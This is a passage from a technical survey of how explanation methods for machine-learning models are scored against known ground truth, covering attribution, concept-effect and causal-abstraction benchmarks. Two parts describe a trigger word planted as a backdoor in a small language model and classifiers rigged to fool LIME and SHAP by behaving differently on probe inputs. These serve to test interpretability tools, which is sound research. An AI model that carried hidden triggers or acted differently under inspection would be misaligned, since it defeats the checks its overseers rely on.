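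An edge detector does not use the network, so it cannot explain how the network works. Its success reflects the test as much as the methods, because the test rewards finding the shape. If a network uses background pixels to cancel noise (suppressors), a faithful explanation would lose marks for including them, and these scores cannot separate that loss from real mistakes. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a network might use only some of a shape's pixels. Measuring the share of total importance that an explanation assigns to the shape avoids penalising it for leaving out unused pixels, but still penalises it for including suppressors.

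They also found that different kinds of network produced quite different explanations for the same task, and warn that this could undermine trust. But if the ground truth is what each network does, different explanations may be correct.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

One way to learn what a trained model relies on is to make every other feature useless for predicting the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They kept each picture's label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, so the expected accuracy of a model that used only the bird was at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. At *r* = 0.5, a model using only the bird would do no better than guessing,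 so a model with 95% accuracy must have relied on the alteration.

Reassigning the labels matters because a model may not use a planted feature. An earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, on the assumption that the model would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy using the animals alone.

They trained 100 models, of which 70 passed 95%, and measured the share of each explanation's total score that fell on the altered region. That share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% that random scores would have given. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, although a model can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other label.

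One study gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. Some researchers read attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention in an attention-based classifier that was over 97% accurate. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. Most of them selected articles almost perfectly, but some also picked uninformative articles when only half of each review contained the signal.

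Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, planted a trigger word in a small language model. They trained the model to give one fixed response whenever the word appeared in a prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, the share of the score on the trigger varied widely:

| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 100% |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 67% |
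| LIME | 37% |
| KernelSHAP, a faster estimate of Shapley values | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |

Removing words one at a time suits this test because a single word controls the response. The method would fail if either of two words could produce the response on its own. In a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% of the importance to the trigger. Some of that drop may be correct, since the trigger had less effect on this model.

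### Models with known arithmetic

If experimenters write a model's formula themselves, they don't have to guess what it learned. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms, such as *x₁* + log(*x₁x₄*). The value of each term is its true contribution to the output. When a term combined two features, they compared its value with the sum of the scores that the explanation method gave those features. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but every method got worse as they added features and interactions to the formulas.

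They also trained models with this additive structure on real data. On housing prices, SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth was 0.001, compared with 0.111 and 0.209 for SHAPR, a version that accounts for correlations between features. Carmichael and Scheirer found this surprising, but it fits the earlier results on Shapley values, because the ground truth here is the model's own formula and correlations in the data are irrelevant to it.

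Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows a single kind of behaviour. In one, a feature can cancel the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The table gives the average squared error of several methods, where 0 is perfect:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | AND | OR |
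|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

Every method handles a weighted sum, but the methods differ when features interact. For example, one feature can cancel another by driving a neuron to zero, and small changes to either feature then don't change the neuron's output. The gradient is zero for both features, so methods that use this gradient give neither any credit.

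The correct scores for AND and OR depend partly on a convention, because the features in an AND matter only together and the formula does not determine how to divide the credit. Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero, and a different rule might change the ranking.

Results from hand-set networks may also not hold for trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the cancelling task, DeepLIFT's error fell from 0.175 to 0.061, even though the trained networks only approximated the formula. The researchers suspect that training spread the cancellation over several neurons, so fewer gradients were zero.

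A test with an exact answer can still expose software bugs. One of the hand-set networks has features that raise the score of every class equally, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign these features zero importance, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had a large error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

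### Exact interventions on simulated inputs

Simulation lets researchers measure how much a trained model relies on a feature without knowing the model's formula. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this by removing one part of a FunnyBirds picture at a time. The original FunnyBirds training set includes birds with missing parts, so such pictures resemble the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted these into time series by tracing each outline and recording its distance from the centre.

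They compared nine methods with the measured effects. One of their scores, called similarity, adds up the overlap between an explanation *e* and the truth *g*:

SIM = Σ min(*eⱼ*, *gⱼ*)

When both lists sum to 1, a perfect explanation scores 1. On the silhouettes, average scores ranged only from 0.29 for LIME to 0.38 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Scores for the last two varied by about 0.43 from picture to picture, so this ranking means little. LIME scored highest, at 0.93, on a different measure, the ability to separate relevant pixels from random ones. DeepLIFT scored 0.56 and Integrated Gradients 0.51, close to the chance level of 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separates the bird from the background by first dividing the picture into regions. However, it did not reliably find which part of the bird mattered.

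On the time series, RISE did best, with a similarity of 0.52, and KernelSHAP did worst, with 0.007. The classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63. This does not undermine the test, because the ground truth is what the model does, whether or not its answers are right.

On tabular data, the plain gradient scored 0.98, far ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.64 and LIME at 0.56. This is largely due to how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the ground truth. They lowered each feature by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, instead explains how the output differs from the output for an input of all zeros, so both methods can be correct about the same model. An intervention gives exact ground truth only for the specific change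 it makes, and a benchmark built on it favours methods that measure the effect of that same change.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

Explanations are especially useful when two models give the same answers for different reasons. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods for models that combine pictures and text by training such a pair. The models answered questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. One set of grids also had red squares on the wrong side of the circle, so a model had to use position. In the other set, every red square was on the correct side, so a model could just count red squares.

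The model trained on the second set correctly answered every question about its own grids but only 49% of those about the other grids. On questions with two reference objects, each described by colour and shape, its accuracy fell to 8%. It still correctly answered every question without spatial relations, which is good evidence that it used the shortcut.

Belsare and colleagues compared explanations of two models, one that used position and one that used a shortcut. They measured what share of each explanation's score fell on the objects that determine the answer, which were the correctly placed red squares and the blue circle. MultiViz assigned these objects about 44% for both models, while MultiSHAP assigned them 62% for the model that used position and 69% for the one that used the shortcut. The researchers conclude that these methods cannot distinguish spatial reasoning from a shortcut.

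The case against MultiViz is strong, because its highlights barely overlapped the relevant objects, but the case against MultiSHAP is weaker. Where the shortcut works, a model needs only the red squares, and all of them count as relevant, so a faithful explanation could score highly. The share of highlighting on the blue circle would be a more direct test, since a model using the shortcut should ignore the circle.

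The treatment of irrelevant objects has a similar problem. Belsare and colleagues argue that changing these objects cannot alter the correct answer, so any score they receive is unfaithful. But moving a misplaced red square to the other side of the circle would alter the answer. A model that reasons correctly has to check where each red square is, so an explanation that gives some credit to a misplaced one may be accurate.

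Simpler tests show that attributions can sometimes reveal a shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on shapes with textured backgrounds. For one kind of network, about 95% of the attribution score fell on the shape when the background gave no clue to the shape, but only about half did when the background gave one.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to comparing explanations with an ideal answer at all. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. In their example, one model weights two features by 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them by 0.5 and 0.3. Common measures that compare only the order or signs of the features give any explanation the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues argue that this rewards explanations that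 obscure the difference between the models.

The objection is sound when the ideal answer comes from the data. If the correct explanation of a horse picture is always the horse, a method loses marks for showing that a classifier relied on a source tag. The objection fails when each model has its own ground truth. The two models in the example have different true weights, and they look the same only because the measures ignore the sizes of those weights. Euclidean distance would put them 0.2 apart. The example is therefore evidence against coarse scoring, rather than against scoring with known answers.

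Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative called AXE, which needs no known answer. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the data that are most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the case being explained. They tested AXE on models that used only race or sex to make real decisions. The models had been rigged to behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that these methods would highlight a feature that the models did not use for real decisions. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten tests, while two measures based on altering the inputs failed in three and seven of them, respectively.

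This is an advantage against deliberate deception, but AXE measures what predicts the output, which can differ from what causes it. In the fruit example, the bowl's weight alone does not predict the output, so AXE would give no credit to an explanation that named only the bowl, even though the model uses it. In the bank example, savings would earn some credit because they rise with income. This problem did not arise with the rigged models, because one feature both determined and predicted their decisions on real cases.

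### Do people benefit from more correct explanations?

A higher score matters to users only if it helps them understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people by controlling how correct the explanations were. They generated wavy lines and hid a peak or a valley in each. This hidden feature determined whether a simulated AI put the line in class A or class B. The lines had many other peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat-map showed people where to look but not which class to choose.

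Each participant saw heat-maps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighted region matched the hidden feature. For the other levels, Baer and colleagues shifted the region so that it overlapped the feature by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

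| Correctness of the heat-map | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but it did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These results suggest a threshold, although four levels are too few to locate it. They also suggest that slightly improving a poor explanation may not help its users.

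With fully correct heat-maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than three quarters of the answers right. Even with fully correct heat-maps, only 14 of 51 people could identify peaks and valleys as the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heat-maps were fully correct, so users with a flawed explanation had little sense of how badly they understood the AI.

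## Scoring claims about the effect of concepts in text

A feature attribution can give a score to the word "she" in a CV, but someone auditing a hiring model usually wants to know the effect of the applicant's gender. Gender is a concept, and a CV may express it through a first name, a pronoun or a sports team, or may not express it at all. To measure its effect, an experimenter needs a second CV, the one the same person would have written if their gender were different.

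### Why concepts are hard to change

Editing one concept in a text often changes others too, whereas masking one pixel leaves the rest of an image unchanged. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit job, loan and university applications to vary 556 concepts, and had another model judge whether the edits changed anything else that could affect the decision. They discarded 235 of the concepts, and only 35% of the concepts for job applications passed. To make applicants look older, the editing model added jobs going back twenty years, and to make them look younger, it compressed their careers into three years. This changed their experience along with their age, and the judge accepted none of the pairs it rated. Edits to the prestige of a university often changed the level of the degree. Adding "(he/him)" after a name passed every time.

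Changing one concept while holding everything else fixed can instead make the text inconsistent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which correlated concepts were not adjusted. For example, if an applicant's age is changed to 25 but the text still gives them twenty years of experience, a model may react to the contradiction.

When an edit that changes a concept also rephrases the text, the rephrasing can produce an effect that has nothing to do with the concept. *RATE* (2024) reports unintended changes of this kind when language models rewrite texts, and warns that they distort the measured effect. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and presented the same facts about each in different ways, such as polished prose or a scrambled layout. Six small language models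 scored the CVs, and the new presentation changed the result of between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates. These include changes from a tie to a narrow preference, so not all were reversals.

### The effect on one text and the average effect

Let *x* be the original text, *x′* the counterfactual text, and *f* the model, which gives a probability for each possible answer. The individual concept effect is

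*T*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)

Suppose a model rates a CV as weak with probability 0.2, promising with 0.5 and outstanding with 0.3, and rates its counterfactual at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The effect is the counterfactual's probabilities minus the original's, or −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2. The average concept effect is the mean of these differences over many texts. It can be zero even if the concept matters a lot, for instance when a change helps half the applicants and hurts the other half equally.

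The definition of a concept's effect depends on what the counterfactual text keeps the same. If gender influences education, changing an applicant's gender might also change the degree on the CV. The total effect of gender includes the effect of that change in degree, while the direct effect holds education fixed, so an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

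*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), an early benchmark, used counterfactuals written by people. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each said about food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest. For example, they might change a rude waiter to a friendly one and leave the review's praise for the lobster as it was. This produced a dataset of 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the text expressed the intended value.

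Changing the food from bad to good in the text raised the ratings given by one classifier, based on the language model BERT, by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. The same change for service raised people's ratings by only 0.98 stars but the classifier's by 1.42, so a correct explanation of the classifier should give 1.42 stars as the effect of service.

Abraham and colleagues compared the effects estimated by several explanation methods with those measured on the edited reviews. Most methods did not beat a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of a friendlier waiter, the baseline finds another review that seems to praise the food, decor and service, then subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the other review. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline used the direction of the change and predicted values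 for all four concepts, while some other methods had neither.

A year later, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the counterfactuals. This method's average error on the same benchmark was 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the baseline and 0.52 for the best method that searched for similar reviews.

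### Counterfactuals from a simulated process

Human editors can only guess what a reviewer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead computes counterfactuals by simulating the process that produces the text and rerunning it with one concept changed. One of its three datasets consists of personal statements for job applications, for which it generates counterfactuals as follows.

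1. **Write a structural causal model.** Gender, race and age affect education, which affects work experience, social status, volunteering and certificates. The equation for education is *E* = 0.4 × (*R* + *A* + *G*) + *ε*, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). *R* numbers four races from 0 to 3, *A* numbers three age groups from 0 to 2, *G* is 0 for women and 1 for men, and *ε* is chance.
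2. **Sample the variables.** Suppose the draw is a white woman in the middle age group, with *R* = 2, *A* = 1, *G* = 0 and *ε* = 0.1. Then *E* is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree.
3. **Have a language model write the text.** GPT-4o, a model from 2024, receives the sampled values, a persona (such as the applicant's motives and a family anecdote) and a template based on a real statement. It does not see the causal graph.
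4. **Change one concept and hold chance fixed.** The applicant becomes a man, while *ε*, the other chance terms, the persona and the template stay the same.
5. **Pass the change on to its effects.** *E* is now 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The higher degree may in turn bring a certificate or more experience.
6. **Write the text again.** GPT-4o receives the new values with the old persona and template. It always picks the most probable next word, because random choices would be a source of chance that nobody could hold fixed.

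The experimenters then run the model under study on both texts and subtract.

In the other two datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses and a disease from forum posts about symptoms. Toker and colleagues explained five models: three small ones trained on the simulated texts, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

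For a text *x* and a concept change *c*, let *T*(*x*, *c*) be the measured effect and *M*(*x*, *c*) the effect according to the explanation. The first score is error distance:

ED = average of dist(*T*(*x*, *c*), *M*(*x*, *c*))

Here dist is the mean of the cosine distance (which compares only directions), the Euclidean distance, and the difference between the overall sizes of the two effects. A perfect score is zero.

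The second score, order-faithfulness, compares two changes, *c₁* and *c₂*, to the same text:

OF = share of cases in which *T*(*x*, *c₁*) − *T*(*x*, *c₂*) and *M*(*x*, *c₁*) − *M*(*x*, *c₂*) have the same sign

The share covers every possible answer of the model and every pair of changes, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose we look only at the probability that a CV is outstanding, and three changes have these effects on it:

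| | Education | Experience | Certificate | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Explainer A | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Explainer B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1 |

Both explainers get every sign right, so the cosine distance is zero. Each effect is a single number, so the other two measures both equal the absolute difference between the estimated and true effects, and the average of all three measures is two thirds of that difference. Explainer A is off by 0.11, 0 and 0.11, an average of 0.073, which gives a score of 0.05. Explainer B is off by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.4, which gives 0.27. A has the smaller error but orders all three pairs of effects wrongly, while B triples every effect but orders every pair correctly. B is therefore better for finding which concept affects the model most, and A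 is better for estimating the size of an effect.

### Which methods did best

The most successful methods search a pool of 500 texts for the three that are most similar to the original and have the new value of the concept. They average the model's outputs for these and subtract its output for the original. The methods differ in how they measure similarity. These are averages over the datasets and models:

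| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, with an untrained version of the encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
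| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

("Untrained" here means not trained on the task.) Even the best method puts about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order.

Its lead also depends on which model it explains. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and so is one of the five explained models. For that model, the method's error is only 0.16. For GPT-4o it is 0.48, against 0.52 for the next best method. For Llama-3.1, the method's error is about the same as that of general sentence similarity. The method may do well partly because the encoder resembles the model it explains.

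Toker and colleagues also tested whether methods could rank concepts by their overall importance to a model. The best matching method ordered between 78% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to concepts, ordered only 33% to 45% correctly, worse than a random ranking would on average.

Counterfactuals written by a language model did poorly here, the opposite of what Gat and colleagues found. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models and crowdworkers both edit as little as possible, and that a method can therefore score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. The methods also draw on different information. The matching methods search texts that the simulation produced, while an editor has no way to guess that in this simulated world a man tends to have more education than a woman with the same background.

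The result also limits where a theorem by Gat and colleagues applies. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly, while for any method that uses only observed data, one can construct a case in which it ranks them wrongly. The proof assumes that the approximations are right on average, and a language model's edits apparently are not.

Two details make the comparison harsher on the written counterfactuals than it should be. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for writing them and chose the one they describe as best, but in their results another prompt had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). Using that prompt would not close the gap, and ties may matter more. For Llama-3.1 on the disease posts, the written counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far below the 0.5 that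 guessing would achieve without ties. A likely reason is that many edits left the model's output unchanged, so the predicted effects were equal and their difference of zero matched neither sign.

### Does the text carry the intended values?

A measured effect can be attributed to a concept only if the texts express that concept. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values. The figure was 100% for the disease posts but only 84.7% for the job applications, or roughly one missing value per applicant. Toker and colleagues think GPT-4o may have left out socially sensitive details. If a statement never mentions race, changing race can affect the model only through education and whatever education affects.

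This check would not catch additions. In one published pair, only the applicant's social status was meant to change, from low to medium, but the second statement adds that the applicant increased client engagement and led teams. The subtraction is still formally exact, because GPT-4o is part of the simulated process and anything it writes in response to the new value counts as an effect of that value. But an employer who reads "the effect of social status" would not expect it to include experience of leading teams. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that even smaller differences in presentation can change a model's scores.

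Annotators found the pairs believable as versions of the same person's text, rating them 4.44 out of 5 on average. The rating was lowest, at 4.07, for the job applications.

### Does the simulated world have to be realistic?

Some of the equations are crude. In the equation for education, being a man has the same effect as moving up one age group, although American women have earned most bachelor's degrees for decades. The numbering of races gives the step from Black to Hispanic the same effect as the step from white to Asian.

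Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation must reflect whatever the model learned, however artificial its training data. This is a good defence of each measured effect but a weaker one of the ranking of methods, because matching works well when the pool contains similar texts, and a simulation with eight concepts and a limited number of templates produces many of them. Texts in real applications vary in more ways. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between synthetic and natural text in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. Three language models relied on similar concepts in structured synthetic tasks, including the simulated disease posts, but each relied on its own concepts in natural text.

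*PopResume* (2026) argues that inserting demographic details by hand can make the relationships between attributes unrealistic, and instead offers 60,800 CVs based on US population data.

The simulated relationships also affect how the benchmark's results on bias can be interpreted. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 react less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, and suggest that this is probably because their developers tried to reduce bias. But the benchmark measures total effects, which include effects that pass through other concepts. In the job applications, race affects an applicant's quality only through education, so a model that ignored race would still react when changing an applicant's race also changed their degree. GPT-4o reacted to education half as strongly as the simulated process implies (0.68 against 1.36), which could by itself explain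 a weak reaction to race.

In the nurse interviews, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o than on any other model (0.72, compared with 0.48 in the simulated process). Race influences which department a nurse works in in these interviews, and the department also had a strong effect on GPT-4o. To find out whether GPT-4o used race itself, an experimenter would have to change race while holding the department and the other consequences of race fixed. *PopResume* proposes a similar separation for hiring, between disparities that arise through job-relevant qualifications and those through proxies for a demographic group.

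## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Experimenters can measure a concept's effect by changing a model's input and comparing the outputs. A claim that a network follows a particular algorithm also covers the steps between input and output, so experimenters have to change values inside the network to test it. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which requires that an intervention on the algorithm and the matching intervention on the network have matching effects.

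### What counts as a match

Besides the function τ, which translates the network's states, the definition needs a function ω to translate interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that if researchers can choose ω freely, two models can each count as an abstraction of the other even though *X₁* affects *X₂* in only one of them. Suppose *X₂* copies *X₁* in one model, and the two variables are independent in the other. If we only set *X₁* in the first model, and only set both variables to the same value in the second, the results always match.

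Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. Fixing some of the network's variables leaves a set of possible network states, which τ turns into a set of algorithm states. If these are exactly the states in which a variable *Y* has the value *y*, the intervention corresponds to setting *Y* to *y*. Writing *L* for the network and *H* for the algorithm:

ω(*X* ← *x*) = (*Y* ← *y*) if τ(all states of *L* with *X* = *x*) = all states of *H* with *Y* = *y*

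Given this ω, *H* is an abstraction of *L* if the translated states match for every input and every intervention in the chosen set.

Some interventions on a detailed model have no counterpart in a simpler one. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote in three groups of 33, and the simpler model includes only each group's total of yes votes and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total. Forcing one person to vote yes only limits the total to between 1 and 33, which no single setting of the total can do, so the comparison has to leave this intervention out.

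A stricter version, called constructive abstraction, suits neural networks better. It gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, with its own translation, and puts neurons that correspond to no variable in a leftover group. Every intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. A neuron can take a huge range of values, so researchers usually test only those that arise when the network processes real inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call interventions limited to these values "input-restricted" in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

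### Swapping a value between two runs

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which runs a network on one input while a chosen part takes the value it had on another. The input being processed is the base, and the input that supplies the value is the source. Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with its adding network and the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third:

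1. Run the algorithm on the base (1, 3, 5). The running total is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the source (4, 5, 6). The running total is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run the algorithm on the base again with the running total set to 9. The answer is 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activity at the site that supposedly holds the running total.
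5. Run the network on the base, overwrite that site with the recorded activity, and let the later layers work as usual.
6. Compare the network's answer with 14.

If the site held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would replace 8 with 11 and the network would output 12. If the site had no role, the output would stay at 9.

The tester needs to know where the network represents a running total, but not which pattern of activity at that site stands for a total of 9. *PLOT* (2026) distinguishes specifying where and how to intervene from specifying what the activity values mean. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues assign the meanings afterwards, by taking the site's activity on each input to stand for the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activity but different values of the variable, this assignment fails and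 the proposed abstraction is wrong.

### All sixteen swaps on XOR

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these predictions that come true. For a variable *V* and *N* possible inputs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all *N*² pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*:

IIA = (1 / *N*²) × Σ [*H*(*b*, with *V* from *s*) = *L*(*b*, with the site from *s*)]

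The square brackets equal 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the earlier XOR example is reversed. The tester proposes *either but not both*, with *u* = *a* OR *b* and *v* = *a* AND *b*, but the network uses *one without the other*, with *p* = *a* AND NOT *b* and *q* = *b* AND NOT *a*. The tester mistakes the site of *p* for the site of *u*. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), the proposed algorithm takes *u* = 1 from the source and keeps *v* = 0 from the base, so it predicts an output of 1, although both inputs give 0 without a swap. In the network, *p* is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output is 0, contrary to the prediction.

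The table shows the predicted output and then the network's output for every pair, with a cross where they differ:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 ✗ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 ✗ |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 ✗ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 ✗ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 ✗ |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 ✗ | 0, 0 |

The prediction holds for 10 of the 16 pairs, so IIA is 0.625, compared with 1 for the right algorithm and site.

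Much of the 0.625 score is automatic. In the four pairs on the diagonal, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the test only checks that the network computes XOR. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA on such pairs is just ordinary accuracy. Without them, the score would be 6 out of 12, or 0.5.

An unused neuron would do even better. Suppose the network had a third neuron that computed *a* OR *b* but had no connection to the output. Anyone could read *u* from it perfectly, yet swapping its value would never change the answer. The algorithm's predictions would still be right for 11 pairs, because in those pairs the swap should make no difference. The sites are much easier to tell apart on the five pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change:

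| Site swapped for *u* | Correct, all 16 pairs | Correct, the 5 pairs with a predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| The true site of *u*, in a network that uses it | 16 | 5 |
| The site of *p* | 10 | 2 |
| The unused neuron | 11 | 0 |

Intermediate scores can also come from a network that almost fits the algorithm. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes a small network that computes *a* AND *b*. Its two neurons are *n₁* = 0.45*a* + 0.05*b* and *n₂* = 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*, and it outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores *a* in one neuron and *b* in the other, then combines them. Testing both variables takes 32 swaps, and the network matches the algorithm's output in 26 of them, so IIA is 81.25%.

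The six failures occur because each neuron also carries a trace of the other input. On (1, 1) the sum is 1.05, which exceeds 1 only because both traces are present. With base (0, 1) and *n₁* taken from (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 1, but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers 0. Testing the network on ordinary inputs would not reveal these failures.

### Finding variables spread over many neurons

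A test can also fail because the tester examined the wrong part of the network. Trying every group of neurons is impractical in a large network, and a variable may not have neurons of its own. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one neuron often takes part in several concepts.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) address both problems with distributed alignment search. They illustrate it with another network for *a* AND *b*, whose two neurons hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs 1 if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. Those values are −0.34 and 0.94 on (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1).

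Suppose we take *a* from (1, 1) and use (0, 1) as the base. The algorithm predicts 1, since both inputs are now 1. Replacing only the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs 0 and the test fails. If we first undo the rotation, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we can replace the first coordinate alone. Rotating the result back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs 1 as predicted.

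For a larger layer, let *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) be its activity on the base and the source, *R* a rotation, and *P* an operation that keeps the *k* coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The swapped activity is

*h\** = *R*⁻¹(*P* *R* *h*(*s*) + (1 − *P*) *R* *h*(*b*))

The tester chooses the layer and *k*, and training finds *R*. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the output that the network should give after the swap. Training adjusts *R* by gradient descent to make those outputs as probable as possible:

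minimise over *R*: Σ −log Prob(network outputs *H*(*b*, with *V* from *s*), given *h\**)

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. If there are several variables, each gets its own coordinates and can take its value from a different source.

Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. In the first hidden layer, the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results reached an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neurons without rotation reached only 0.60. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. By the third layer, all the algorithms scored close to 0.5, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

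These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. Sutter and colleagues use a fairer test, with pairs kept out of training, because the search maximises the agreement that IIA measures. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Restricting the search to rotations also matters, because Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm would fit if there were no limit on how the network's activations could be redescribed.

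*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search for causal mechanisms to a larger language model, Alpaca. It used boundless distributed alignment search, a variant that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

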